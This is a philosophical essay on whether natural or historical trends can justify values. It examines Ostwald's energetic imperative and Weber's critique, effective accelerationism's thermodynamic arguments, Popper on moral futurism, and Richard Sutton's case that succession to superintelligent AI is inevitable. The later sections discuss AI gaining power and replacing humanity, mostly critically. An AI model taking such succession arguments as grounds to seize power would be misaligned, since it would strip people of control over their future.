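Energy rate density could still indicate how well societies are doing, even if it isn't what makes them good. Chaisson seems to use it this way in *Energy Budgets of Evolving Nations and Their Growing Cities* (2022), which connects energy budgets with how well human societies fare. People in rich countries use far more energy than their ancestors did, and most of them live longer. Chaisson estimates energy rate density at about 40,000 for hunter-gatherers, 100,000 for early farmers and 2 million for people in developed countries today.

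Higher energy rate density does not reliably go with better lives, even within human history. Many archaeologists think that early farmers were shorter, sicker and worse fed than the hunter-gatherers before them, though the farmers' energy rate density was more than twice as high.

### Big Historians and moral lessons

Other Big Historians have mostly used rising complexity to organize their story, without arguing that it is good. Maximillian Barnett, in the Journal of Big History, thinks they have described this rise very well but said too little about whether it should continue. He believes complexity is close to what many different ideas of progress have in common, and warns that more of it doesn't necessarily lead to results everyone would welcome.

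Barnett also notes that a system's energy rate density may be highest while the system is being destroyed. A star reaches its peak value in a supernova, and if a ruler wiped out humanity with nuclear weapons, our society would reach its highest value ever. Barnett proposes counting only the stable, controlled use of energy that a system needs to maintain itself. He also wants Big Historians to track "useful" complexity, meaning increases in complexity that have contributed to the emergence of a complex society of advanced sentient beings.

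This removes the worst cases, but it does so by putting something we already care about into the definition. Barnett acknowledges that the story appears centered on human beings, and says one could tell it about intelligent life elsewhere. Someone who values such societies can use the idea of useful complexity to study how they arise, but she can't cite the long rise of useful complexity as evidence that they are good, because she counted only the changes that led to them.

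## Opposite duties drawn from the second law of thermodynamics

Chaisson measured the free energy that flows through things. A given amount of free energy can do work only once, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents anyone from turning all the waste heat back into free energy. Early in the twentieth century, the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald concluded from this that people should waste as little free energy as they can. About a hundred years later, the founders of effective accelerationism also started from thermodynamics, but concluded that people should help civilization consume free energy on a larger and larger scale.

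### Ostwald's rule against waste

Ostwald, who won the 1909 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought that every event is a change in energy, and he wanted to base the study of society on this idea too. In *Ostwald, Weber und die ‚energetischen Grundlagen‘ der Kulturwissenschaft*, the philosopher Matthias Neuber follows Ostwald's argument through several books.

In *Die Energie* (1908), Ostwald claims that every occupation exists to turn energy into some form that people want. He therefore judges both a prince and a bicycle by how well they avoid waste. A good prince keeps the machinery of state running with little friction, and a good bicycle makes the daily trip to work easier.

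The next year, in a book on the energetic foundations of the study of culture, he defined this measure exactly. If someone starts with an amount A of raw energy and gets an amount B in the form she wants, the ratio B/A is what engineers call the efficiency of the conversion, and it is always less than one. By Ostwald's figures, a kerosene lamp turned about 3% of the energy in its fuel into light and a modern gas lamp about 10%, so the gas lamp gave more than three times as much light for the same energy.

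Ostwald thought culture had two tasks, to find more raw energy and to use it more efficiently. He considered efficiency more important, because a growing population would need ever more energy. He counted law and peace as advances in culture because people and nations waste less energy when they settle disputes by law than when they fight. His rule was "Vergeude keine Energie, verwerte sie!" ("Waste no energy, use it!"), and in 1912 he published *Der energetische Imperativ* ("The Energetic Imperative").

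Put briefly, the argument is:

1. Everything people do uses up free energy.
2. Nobody can get back the free energy they have used up.
3. So people ought not to waste it.

Ostwald later tried to explain how the second law gives rise to values. If we could reverse every process without using up free energy, he wrote, we could escape any unwanted situation and would have no reason to value one thing over another. But reversing a process uses free energy, and our supply is limited. This explains why mistakes are hard to undo, but not which things are mistakes. A potter who drops a vase can't undo the fall, but she regrets it only because she wanted the vase whole, and someone who thought it ugly might be relieved.

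### Weber's review

The sociologist Max Weber (1984) called Ostwald's book "pitifully bad" in *"Energetic" Theories of Culture*, first published in German in 1909. He admired Ostwald as a chemist and agreed that students of society could learn something from energy accounts, but he objected that Ostwald had derived standards of value from the facts of his own science. He thought this was typical of what he called naturalism.

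Ostwald called his ratio *Güteverhältnis*, from *Güte*, which can mean goodness of heart. In *Translator's Note to "Energetic" Theories of Culture*, Mikkelsen (1984) says he and his co-translator translated this as "goodness proportion" instead of "efficiency" because Ostwald used the term to turn a description into praise. Mikkelsen also notes Weber's repeated point that a condition may exist in a society without being one that should exist.

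Weber says that calling one culture more advanced than another because it uses energy better is a tautology if "advanced" simply means "using energy better", and often false if the word has its ordinary meaning. For example, a cabinetmaker's fine table takes a great deal of energy to make, yet gives no more heat when burned than a lump of wood of the same size. By Ostwald's standard, a cheaper way of making paint counts as artistic progress but a better painting does not. Weber mockingly suggests that the ideal painter would specialize in explosions and sea battles, to get the most energy conversion per square meter of canvas.

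Weber also applies the argument to punishment. If the aim is to keep order with as little energy as possible, prisons are a poor choice, because they need walls and guards. Beating and hanging take much less. Ostwald wanted to preserve an offender's ability to work, so by this standard, Weber argues, pensioners, philologists and historians, who do nothing for efficiency, should be hanged, while workers and chemists should only be beaten. If Ostwald rejects this, he has to admit that he is judging by something other than energy.

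Ostwald's ratio can rank different ways of getting B, but it gives no reason to want B. A siren that turns 30% of its power into sound is better by this measure than one that turns 5% into sound, but people living nearby may still prefer the second. The ratio also doesn't rank the things people might want. Neuber reports another of Weber's examples, that a paranoiac's ramblings and a great intellectual achievement both take energy, and that nobody could tell them apart by measuring that energy.

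Ostwald also held that living things try to secure the longest possible life for their species as a whole. Weber asks, "So what do I care about 'the species'?" His objection is that he can't see how any duty toward the species could follow from an efficiency ratio, not that nobody should care about it.

Weber thought Ostwald was wrong about history too. Human muscle, he said, turned chemical energy into work more efficiently than the best machine of the time, yet machines were replacing it. A factory owner who replaces hand looms with mechanical ones compares costs and prices, which don't rise and fall with the energy used to make a yard of cloth.

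### Happiness as the goal

Ostwald did not reply to Weber, and he attributed the hostile reviews to his critics' ignorance of the laws of energy. Stewart (2014) defends Ostwald in *Sociology, Culture and Energy*, blaming Weber's review for most of sociologists' neglect of him and arguing that they can learn from Ostwald's attention to what energy means in a culture.

Neuber defends his ethics. He points out that Ostwald regarded happiness as the goal of all culture. The rule against waste is then like "If you want to stay dry, take an umbrella", which Kant called a hypothetical imperative because it applies to people who have a certain aim. On this reading, Ostwald did not try to get an "ought" from an "is". He started from a value and used physics to find the means:

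1. People ought to live happily.
2. They live more happily the more free energy they have for their own purposes.
3. The supply is limited, and using it destroys it.
4. So people ought not to waste it.

This is a much better argument, and it led Ostwald to farsighted advice. He warned that the world's coal would run out and recommended water power and machines that run on sunlight. Green plants store only 1% or 2% of the sunlight they receive, and he thought an invention that did a few percent better would relieve more misery than all the charities in the world. He hoped that people would one day live gracefully on little energy and look back on his time as barbarous.

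If happiness is the goal, however, the rule has to give way whenever waste makes people happier. A candle turns much less of its energy into light than an electric lamp does, but a couple may enjoy their dinner more by candlelight. Ostwald could say that the candle isn't wasteful because it serves a purpose. But then "waste" means energy that does nobody any good, and we can't apply the rule until we know what does people good.

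Ostwald himself went further, claiming in 1913 that the formula for happiness and the energetic imperative were identical, because nature favors creatures that use energy well and also creatures that enjoy doing so. Spencer had used much the same argument to show that more evolved conduct is more pleasant. It is no stronger here, since a worker on a perfectly efficient assembly line may be miserable.

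Ostwald's call for thrift also opposes the trend. Free energy dissipates whatever people want, and he asks them to make the most of it before it is gone. In this he is closer to T. H. Huxley's gardener than to Guyau, who held that the direction of life determines what is good.

### The e/acc notes

Jezos and bayeslord want people to go along with the trend. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* they reason roughly as follows:

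1. Matter rearranges itself so as to capture energy from its surroundings.
2. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has captured more free energy and turned it into more entropy.
3. Living things do this, and more copies of them do it faster, so evolution is a case of the same principle.
4. Intelligence is another case, because it helps living things find resources. So are companies, states and markets, which compete for resources as organisms do.
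5. So we should help the process accelerate.

The first four lines are meant as science, although several are speculative. The notes list the fifth as one of the movement's goals, with no argument for it beyond the first four. The wording makes this step from science to goals look smaller than it is. For example, Jezos and bayeslord say that more creatures consuming free energy faster is "more optimal" thermodynamically. "Optimal" ordinarily means best, but here it can only mean more probable.

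The same reasoning leads Jezos and bayeslord to give up any special allegiance to biology. If what matters is how much free energy a mind can capture, whether it is made of cells or chips matters only if one kind captures more. Most free energy lies beyond the solar system, and they think intelligence will have to move to nonbiological hardware to reach it. They compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the earth is the center of the universe. They add that if our ancestors had all feared offshoots from their own species, our "higher form of intelligence" would never have appeared. People can be glad that those offshoots led to human beings, but whether they should welcome the next one depends on what they value about human beings.

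The physics comes from Jeremy England, who studied systems that exchange heat with their surroundings while an outside source of energy keeps acting on them. He built on G. E. Crooks's 1999 result, which compares a process with the same process run backward. A process that gives off 10 natural units of entropy to its surroundings is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as its reverse. England extended this to compare two outcomes that might follow from the same starting point. According to *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, the comparison depends on how close each outcome is to equilibrium, how easily each change could reverse, how much energy the system dissipates on the way, and how consistent that amount is from one path to another. An outcome with more dissipation is more probable if the other factors are equal, which they seldom are. Lifeless Mercury turns roughly as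 much sunlight into heat as the earth does, and a patch of bare soil does so about as well as the same patch with a tree on it. The universe as a whole has no known outside source of energy, so it doesn't meet the conditions of England's result, and no term in his equation measures intelligence. Jezos and bayeslord go far beyond him when they conclude that the universe favors smarter civilizations.

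### What we expect and what we require

An e/acc thread on Twitter tries to justify the step from "probable" to "should". The author mocks "doomers" who object that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is", and answers that we can derive "what ought to be (what is probable)" from the equations of thermodynamics.

"Ought" can express an expectation, which is only a prediction, and Richards used it in this sense. A doctor can say of a patient, "He ought to be dead by now," without criticizing anyone for keeping him alive. But if she says that his family ought to have visited him, she is talking about what they were required to do, and she could be right even if nobody expected them to come.

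If the two meanings were the same, nothing people usually do could be wrong. Most drivers on an empty highway will probably exceed the speed limit, so they would be required to. Hardly anyone gives a kidney to a stranger, so the few who do would be doing something they ought not to do.

The author of the thread admits to mixing up the two definitions on purpose, but then argues that culture brings them together. The argument goes like this:

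1. What people ought to do depends on their values, and their values come from their culture.
2. Cultures compete, and the ones that survive have values that help their members grow in number and power.
3. Thermodynamics makes this kind of growth probable.
4. So in the long run, what people ought to do converges on what is probable.

Selection among cultures can be powerful. Suppose one people grows by 1% a year because it marries girls off at fourteen, while another does not and grows by 0.5%. If they start out equal, after 500 years the first will outnumber the second by about twelve to one. Before long, nearly everyone alive might think that girls ought to marry at fourteen, but we could still ask whether they were right. The argument moves from what people value to what they ought to do, so it needs the further premise that whatever a culture values is right for its members.

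The author could accept that premise, but it would imply that people whose culture distrusts acceleration ought to resist it, at least until selection has replaced them. An accelerationist would not want to recommend this.

The second line is also doubtful. An idea can spread because people copy it, whether or not it helps their population grow. Smoking spread around the world although it kills smokers, and many countries have adopted the ideal of a small family, which slows their population growth.

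Jezos doesn't leave values to selection. In AlphaGrowth's transcript *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, he says that "you have to memetically engineer culture" to get the better future "we want". He might reply that his campaign is part of the competition between cultures. But his opponents' campaigns are too, and he prefers his own because of the future he wants.

### Speed against thrift

According to Weber's summary, Ostwald recognized that an energy conversion that wasted nothing would have to be infinitely slow, and that people speed it up because they value time. He concluded that there is always a best compromise between speed and avoiding waste.

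The second law can't determine where the compromise lies. Suppose an engine takes in heat at 600 kelvin (327°C) and releases it at 300 kelvin (27°C). By the second law, it can turn at most 1 − 300/600, or 50%, of the heat into work, and only an engine that ran infinitely slowly would reach that limit. In a standard simple model, an engine that runs fast enough to deliver the most power turns only 1 − √(300/600), or about 29%, of the heat into work. A barge owner with weeks to spare would want to be close to 50%, while an ambulance driver might be happy with 29%. Both engines obey the second law, and which is better depends on things like how urgent the trip is.

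Ostwald and the founders of e/acc, Jezos and bayeslord, could therefore agree on every equation and still give opposite advice. Ostwald treats the rise in entropy as a loss incurred in getting what people want, so he wants to keep it low. The founders of e/acc treat it as a sign of where the universe is going. Neither attitude follows from the law, since Ostwald's depends on his belief that people should be happy, and e/acc's must depend on some value too.

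### Utility, growth and consciousness

A defender of e/acc might reply that nobody in the movement wants entropy for its own sake. Accelerationists don't recommend burning down warehouses, even though a fire turns free energy into entropy much faster than a warehouse's owner does. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* supports this reply. Early on, Jezos and bayeslord write about turning free energy into entropy, but when they explain the "will of the universe" they write about turning it into "utility".

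This change makes the view more sensible and brings it closer to Ostwald's. If two mills make the same number of blankets and one uses half as much energy, the wasteful mill is better by the standard of entropy, but the frugal one is better by the standard of utility because it leaves energy for making something else. Ostwald, like Jezos and bayeslord, wanted a larger supply of raw energy, but he would disagree with them about pace, because he thought a lasting economy had to run on each year's sunlight instead of using up its coal reserves.

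Jezos and bayeslord don't define utility. They seem mostly to mean usefulness for gaining resources and helping civilization grow. A hospice has almost no utility in that sense, because it spends money and skilled work on people who will never produce anything again. If utility is whatever serves growth, we still need a reason to think a bigger civilization is better than a smaller one with good hospices.

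Economists use "utility" differently, to mean how well people get what they prefer, and in that sense a hospice may have a great deal of utility. Acceleration would then be good if it gave people more of what they want. This is a reasonable standard, and much of the public argument about AI is about whether faster progress would meet it. To settle that, we would have to look at things like medicine, wages and the risk of disaster, and the second law would be of little help.

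Weber already knew of a similar quantity from Ernest Solvay, the Belgian industrialist to whom Ostwald dedicated his 1909 book. Solvay's formula for how much a person's energy is worth to society multiplies the energy the person has available for work by a coefficient for how socially useful the work is. Weber remarked that he and Solvay would surely use totally different coefficients, and asked how anyone would set them for Napoleon, Goethe or Oscar Wilde. Solvay could measure the energy in calories, but the coefficient contained every judgment about what a life was worth.

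The notes' argument for variety also has this problem. Jezos and bayeslord cite a theorem of the biologist R. A. Fisher, roughly that natural selection raises average fitness faster when fitness varies more. They infer that free markets, where people try many things, adapt better than central planners. But the theorem concerns how fast a population adapts to whatever its conditions reward, so if a market rewards fraud, variety will make fraud more effective sooner.

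Jezos and bayeslord may value consciousness separately from growth. They write about carrying "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to the stars. According to a commenter on the LessWrong post *based beff jezos and the accelerationists*, Jezos has said that a world with less consciousness in it would have lower value. In their notes, they also tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which would be clever but unconscious, because these would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage. They give no evidence for this, and England's equation contains nothing about consciousness. But someone who cared only about growth would have no reason to worry about zombies. If unconscious machines turned out to capture more energy than conscious ones, Jezos would have to choose between consciousness and the trend, and the commenter's report suggests that he would choose consciousness.

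The movement's best-known founder has nevertheless continued to appeal to physics. Forbes identified Jezos in 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing and co-founded Extropic. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes his boast that e/acc is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". In July 2026 he gave an interview for the documentary *Machine God*, and the physicist Steve Hsu released the interview on his podcast, Manifold, as *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. Nearly 23 minutes of it cover the "physics framework", and other parts cover "Accelerate or Die" and whether to pause AI.

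Verdon's "thermodynamic god" is presumably half a joke, but unlike Teilhard's God it has no purposes for people to carry out.

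## The argument that what is coming is therefore right

Some people who argue from a trend say that its outcome is coming and that we had better be on its side, without claiming that it serves anyone's purpose or even that they like it. Karl Popper examined this view in *The Open Society and Its Enemies Volume 2* (1945). His main example was Karl Marx, who predicted that revolution would replace capitalism with communism. Richard Sutton now says that intelligent machines or augmented people will inevitably succeed us, though he also has other reasons for welcoming them.

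### Changing the date

Popper begins with moral positivism, the view that the only moral standard is the one that exists. He attributes it mainly to the German philosopher Hegel. If the existing order sets the standard, whoever holds power is right. Nobody can criticize that order on moral grounds, because the only standard they could use comes from it.

Moral futurists take their standard of right from the coming order. They can criticize the present, which makes them look bolder than moral positivists, but they can't criticize the future. Popper thinks the two theories differ only in whether the standard comes from the present or the future, and that this is a matter of degree, because one can say that the future starts "to-morrow, or in 500 years, or in 100".

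If what is coming is right, then what is right can depend on which future date we choose. By this argument, a German in 1930 who could foresee the next twenty years ought to support the Nazis if he judged by who would be in power in 1940, and oppose them if he judged by who would be in power in 1950. He could wait for the final outcome, but Popper points out that none of us will live to see it. There is also no reason to think that whatever comes last is best, and the last year of a person's life, for example, seldom is.

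Popper says that a futurist who calls people cowards for siding with today's rulers is open to the same charge, because he sides with tomorrow's. Popper suspects that people find it hard to trust their consciences and to resist joining the winners. That may be true of many futurists, but some communists went to prison or died for a victory they did not expect to see, and it would be unfair to call them cowards. Whether their cause was good did not depend on whether it would win.

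Popper instead separates facts from decisions. He thinks it is probably false that all people are born equal, but that this doesn't matter to equality before the law, which is a demand people can decide to fight for. "Neither nature nor history can tell us what we ought to do," he writes. So someone who foresees which side will win may still choose the other. A clerk in an occupied city in 1940 might have felt sure that the occupation would outlast her and still have refused to type the lists of people to be deported. Her refusal would have been just as right if the occupation had not ended within five years.

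Popper uses "historicism" for the belief that history follows laws toward a fixed end. He compares the historicist to a man who picks his lottery number from horoscopes and dreams, because both hope to avoid responsibility for a choice. In another passage, which *Karl Popper on Scientific Ethics* (2010) reproduces, he claims that a scientific code that answered every moral question would destroy personal responsibility and therefore ethics. That claim seems too strong by his own account, because he holds that we are responsible for the standards we choose, so anyone who followed the code would be responsible for following it.

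Popper doesn't mean that such decisions are arbitrary. Lütge, in *Popper's Ethics*, lists among his main theses that people can criticize norms by their consequences and make moral progress through experience.

### Popper's reading of Marx

Popper finds moral futurism implicit in Marx's work. Marx wanted to discover the laws by which societies develop, and he strongly opposed attempts to justify socialism morally. In a passage that the libertarian Mises Institute quotes, Popper says Marx's scientific socialism announces the coming change and makes people conscious of their parts in it, but doesn't explain how to build socialist institutions.

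Marx also thought that the dominant morality of a society reflects the interests of the people who control its production. Together, these views suggest an argument like this:

1. Every society's moral standards reflect the interests of the class that controls production.
2. No standard stands above all classes.
3. In the society that is coming, the workers will control production.
4. So we should judge by the workers' standards.

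But if no standard stands above all classes, the workers' standards have no more authority than any other class's, and coming later doesn't give them more. A factory owner could accept every premise of the argument, reject its conclusion, and go on judging by the standards of his own class for as long as that class lasted.

Marx's defenders can deny that he argued this way. Kamenka (1962) points out in *The Ethical Foundations of Marxism* that Marx wrote nothing devoted directly to moral philosophy and rejected the idea of ethics as a normative science, a science of what people ought to do. Someone who rejects that idea is unlikely to be deriving what people ought to do from what will happen. Marx may have both predicted the end of capitalism and hated capitalism without basing either on the other.

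Popper supplies the best evidence for this reading. He says that Marx's condemnation of capitalism was fundamentally moral, and that Marx hated the system because it resembled slavery in forcing people to sell themselves on the market. If Marx had been a moral futurist, he would have had to approve of capitalism once convinced that it would last forever, but nothing in Popper's account suggests that he would have. Popper hoped that Marx's sense of social responsibility and love of freedom would outlast his prophecies.

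The Marxist philosopher Maurice Cornforth offers a different defense in *The Open Philosophy and the Open Society* (1968), a book-length reply to Popper. He presents Marxism as a scientific outlook that seeks to work out and test ideas and policies. On this account, Marxists can drop a prediction that fails. This reasonably answers the charge of prophecy, but it doesn't settle where Marxists get their aims. A government can test whether nationalizing the mines raises miners' wages, but the test matters only to people who already want miners to be better off.

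Popper describes how a forecast changed the aims of communist parties. Marx had predicted that workers would grow poorer until they revolted. The parties therefore backed every demand for better pay, expecting employers to refuse and the workers to conclude that only revolution would help. But employers often gave in, and the workers became more interested in bargaining than in revolution. The parties, which had originally wanted a revolution to end misery, then began to encourage disasters in order to bring one about, on the principle that "the worse things are, the better they are". This lost them the workers' trust.

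### Whether anyone can know what is coming

Popper also doubted that anyone could predict the course of history. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives two of his arguments. One is purely logical:

1. What people know affects what happens in society.
2. What people know changes over time.
3. Nobody can predict what people will know, because then they would know it already.
4. So nobody can predict the course of society.

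This argument proves less than Popper wanted. In 1930 nobody could have explained how to make a transistor, but an engineer might reasonably have predicted that radios would become smaller and cheaper. We can often predict that people will find a solution without knowing what it will be. The argument works against forecasts that depend on the details of future discoveries, such as a 1930 description of how offices would work in 2000.

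His other argument is that historicists confuse trends with laws, as Moore thought Spencer did. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, but no society is like that. A pandemic, or a new technology that helped authoritarian governments, might end a long trend toward freedom.

Marx's own predictions had mixed success. Popper credits him with seeing that unrestrained capitalism would not last and that organized workers would help end it. But Marx expected the state to lose influence, and it gained influence everywhere. He also expected workers' misery to increase, but child labor declined and working hours fell.

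Popper adds that even a correct prediction may prove little, because people who believe it may work to make it come true. He thought Marx's prophecies might well have come true in this way.

### Sutton's four premises

Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries actions and learns from rewards which ones work, and he won the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's highest honor. Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, contains his argument that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable:

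1. No government or organization gives humanity a unified view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four. None of them includes a word like "good" or "ought", so this part of Sutton's case is a forecast.

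Popper's logical argument doesn't apply to Sutton's claim that researchers will figure out intelligence, because Sutton predicts the discovery without claiming to know its content. Popper's point about conditions is more relevant to Sutton's claim that humanity has no unified view. The lack of a world government doesn't by itself make agreement impossible. In 1987, governments agreed to cut back the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they later gave up almost all of them. Giving up intelligent machines would be much harder, because countries and companies have far more to gain from them.

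Sutton's claim about power resembles the e/acc claim that nature favors higher intelligence, though he doesn't base it on physics. The best evidence for it is that humans dominate other animals. The evidence within our own species is weaker, since the most intelligent people seldom rule. Sutton could reply that the gap between superintelligence and us will be more like the gap between us and chimpanzees. Even so, superintelligence could gain power without gaining all of it.

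An argument with four premises would also have to be very strong to show that something is "inevitable." Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, and thinks the premises are independent, should be only about 66% sure that all four are true.

Sutton makes his forecast more likely to come true by defining succession broadly. It would include succession to augmented humans, such as our great-grandchildren running the world with the help of memory implants, and succession to digital intelligence, even if the machines killed everyone. A person could therefore be nearly certain that succession will happen and have no idea whether to look forward to it.

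### What Sutton asks people to feel

Sutton concedes that the outcome could be good or bad. He says he is trying to be realistic and to ask how people should feel. He makes several recommendations, and his reasons for them are of different kinds:

| What Sutton says | The reason he gives |
|---|---|
| People should think positively about succession | It continues a very old effort to understand the mind, and the present world is "pretty bad" |
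| People should be proud of it | It begins a new stage of the universe |
| People should not insist on controlling the future | Their control is limited, and they would fight over it |
| Change should be voluntary | He calls this very important, without giving a further reason |

Someone could value self-understanding, or dislike having change forced on people, whether or not succession was coming. Only the recommendation about pride depends on nature having a direction.

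Sutton asks us to set aside our human position and take the point of view of the universe. He sees four stages, in which dust gathered into stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things are now giving rise to designed entities. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. For example, parents can make an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. He says designers understand what they make, so they can change it in new ways and at different speeds, and machines that people design may design other machines.

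This would be a very large change, but large changes can be terrible. The asteroid that helped kill off the dinosaurs also began a new stage of life on earth. Sutton's stages show that designed minds would be new, so he needs another reason to think they would be an improvement. He may have one, because he thinks understanding is better than blind copying. But the machines he prefers would learn continually from experience, so their designers might understand how they learn without knowing what they have learned to do, just as parents can know a great deal about education without knowing what their children have learned.

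Pride in an outcome is also hard to justify if the outcome was inevitable. Scientists who publish a discovery a month before a rival team can be proud of being first or of doing the work well, even though the other team would have made the discovery anyway. If designed minds were certain to appear whatever anyone did, nobody could take much credit for their appearance, though people could still be proud of having made them kind.

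Sutton said that it is "our choice" whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or to be horrified by them. Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, because Nazis were human and we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton's remark about choice is close to Popper's view that facts alone can't determine our decisions. But whether these successors would treat people well is a question of fact, and it doesn't depend on whether we call them offspring.

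Patel made a similar point about Sutton's openness to change. Someone in Russia in the 1900s might have been right that the tsar governed badly, but would still have needed to know what kind of change was available.

Sutton also warns against a feeling of entitlement, the thought that we were here first and should always have things our way. The warning is fair, since arriving first is no achievement, but neither is arriving later. He advises people to work toward their own local goals and not to tell the universe how to develop. But if a woman's local goal is for her grandchildren to run their own town, and succession threatened that, his advice would give her a reason to oppose succession.

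Change could be inevitable and still be voluntary, as Sutton wants. A mountain village may be sure to empty within fifty years because its young people keep moving to the city, though nobody forces them to go. Succession might happen in the same way. The difficulty is with people who don't want it. If the most intelligent things gain the power, as he expects, those things will decide whether anyone can refuse.

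### If resistance is futile

The best argument from inevitability says nothing about pride or the stages of the universe:

1. Succession will happen whatever anyone does.
2. It is pointless to resist what will happen whatever anyone does.
3. So people should stop resisting and adapt.

At its best, this argument supports preparing for what is coming, and people prepare for bad things as well as good ones. If a town's only mine will run out in ten years, the town should spend those years training its miners for other work, and a mayor who spent them disputing the geologists' report would be doing harm. But the miners can train for other jobs and still think the closure is a disaster.

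The claim that resistance is pointless is false as it stands. Every patient will die, but a doctor who gives one of them ten more years has not wasted her time. Delaying succession might likewise give another generation the chance to live as it wished, or researchers more time to learn how to make the new minds safe. And some people resist because they don't want to take part in a wrong, like the clerk who refused to type the lists.

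Adapting to what is coming can also be wrong. A man who foresees a police state could adapt early by informing on his neighbors, and he might benefit from it.

Sutton's premises also don't show that succession will happen whatever anyone does. He expects it partly because he predicts that people won't agree on how the world should be run. Suppose a fisherman expects the other boats to empty a lake whether or not he holds back. He may be right, but it doesn't follow that the lake would be emptied even if they all held back. If he convinces the others that nothing can save it, they will have less reason to try, and his forecast will help cause the outcome, as Popper thought Marx's might have.

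If some kind of succession is coming, it becomes more important to influence which kind. Suppose ten successions are possible, one good and nine terrible. If we knew that one of them had to happen, we would have a strong reason to work for the good one. The broader Sutton makes his forecast, the more likely it is to come true, and the more room it leaves to influence which succession happens.

Patel suggested that we treat AIs as sensible parents treat children. Such parents try to raise their son to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but they don't plan to make him president. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel doubted it, but said this doesn't prevent us from giving our children a good education. Sutton seemed to accept much of this, though he expects that children will always come up with values their parents find strange.

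Marx also left room for this kind of influence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that people who understood where history was going could lessen the "birth pangs" of the new society. They could do this even if nobody could prevent that society from arriving, and their reason would be that suffering is bad.

### Keeping power without a cosmic reason

The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave the name "successionism" to the view that humanity should give way to AI. In 2026 an essayist who opposes successionism argued that people don't owe the universe a justification for continuing to exist. In the essayist's view, people may protect themselves and their descendants, and keep power over their own part of the world, even if someone proved that another kind of being would make better use of it.

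One reader replied that this is also a case of might makes right, with human beings having the might because they happen to exist now. If people may pursue their goals simply because they have them, then the founders of AI companies may too, and a powerful AI might one day claim the whole universe on the same grounds. The reader thought the essayist faced a dilemma, because the strongest will get their way if he doesn't say what makes things valuable, but if he does, someone may show that machines would have more of it.

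In Popper's terms, the reader was accusing the essayist of siding with the powers that be. But a right to protect one's own doesn't have to rest on power. A woman may keep her house without proving that she would use it better than a stranger who wants it. The same rule protects weak owners against strong strangers and forbids her to take the stranger's house. It is a moral rule, though, so the essayist would have to defend it like any other. It might also protect AIs, if they are beings that can own things, and it gives nobody a claim to the rest of the universe.

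Saying what is valuable is less dangerous for the essayist than the reader suggests. A father who loves his daughter would not exchange her for a cleverer and kinder child, because he values her partly for being the particular person she is. People may value humanity in the same way. Replacement is a more serious threat for someone who thinks that all value lies in the total amount of some quality, such as happiness or intelligence, that machines might have more of.

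The hardest objection to answer is that humans could lose their power without anyone violating their rights. If the farmers in a valley sell their land one by one to a company that pays well, the company may own the whole valley after thirty years without robbing anyone. A rule that lets people keep their property also lets them sell it. Anyone who wants to limit such sales needs to show that a valley of farmers, or a world run by humans, has something worth keeping.

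The reader also imagined people who come to know an AI so compassionate and wise that they would rather have it as their descendant than have children. They might be making a terrible mistake, but they could still give its compassion and wisdom as their reason if such AIs were rare and dying out.

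## Whether a trend can tell anyone what to do

Someone who accepts that whatever nature tends toward is good still has to work out what to do. In his essay *Nature*, published posthumously in 1874, Mill examined the old advice to follow nature and concluded that it was either useless or bad.

### Mill's two senses of "nature"

Mill says that nature, in the wider sense, is everything that happens or could happen, including what people make. A steam engine is as natural as a waterfall, because the engineer only moves things to where the steam can push them. Nobody can avoid following nature in this sense. A man follows its laws whether he eats his lunch or swallows poison, so telling him to follow nature doesn't help him choose.

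In the narrower sense, nature is whatever happens without people intending it. We could at least try to follow nature in this sense, but Mill thought it would be irrational, because the point of doing anything is to change what would have happened otherwise. Even ploughing a field or wearing a coat interferes with nature. He also thought it would be immoral. Nature kills everyone, often slowly, and floods and locusts destroy poor people's property, so he concluded that anyone who imitated it would be "the wickedest of men".

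Some people answer that nature's horrors serve good ends. Mill replied that even if they do, nobody thinks we would serve those ends by committing the same horrors ourselves. He also doubted that people really believe the horrors serve good ends, since they would then have to think it impious to cure a toothache or put up an umbrella.

Mill's reasoning also applies to trends. Some trends, such as the rise of entropy, continue whatever anyone does. The action-guidance objection is that every choice is equally consistent with such a trend, so the trend can't help anyone choose. Other trends, such as the growth of cities, depend on what people do, so advice to promote them can guide choices. The indiscriminateness objection is that processes of this kind can favor terrible outcomes as readily as good ones, so someone who supports whatever they favor will support both.

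### A kilogram of gasoline

Suppose someone believes that more entropy is better, as parts of the e/acc notes suggest. He has a kilogram of gasoline, and a nearby hospital has lost power. He could put the gasoline in the hospital's generator or burn it in a field.

The gasoline releases about 45 million joules when it burns. In the field, all of this ends up as heat in the air and the ground, at about 300 kelvin (27°C). The entropy gained is the heat divided by the temperature:

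45,000,000 J ÷ 300 K = 150,000 J/K

The generator turns perhaps a quarter of the energy into electricity, which runs lamps and a ventilator. The walls absorb the lamplight and warm slightly, and the air from the ventilator soon stops moving as its energy becomes heat. By the next day, all 45 million joules are in the surroundings at about 300 kelvin. The entropy gained is again about 150,000 J/K, so someone who judged only by entropy would have no reason to prefer the hospital.

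He might judge by speed instead, since e/acc is about acceleration. If the fire lasts five minutes and the generator runs for an hour, the fire produces entropy twelve times as fast, so by that standard he should burn the gasoline in the field.

A defender could say that we should also count the energy a patient uses after the ventilator saves her. At the world average of about 2.6 kilowatts per person, she will turn another 45 million joules into heat in about five hours, so saving her will soon produce far more heat than the alternative. This gives the right answer for a bad reason. If the staff could save only one of two patients, the same reasoning would require them to pick the one who used more energy, for example by driving more. It may not even give the right answer, because if people will eventually burn all the oil they can reach, saving her changes only when it is burned.

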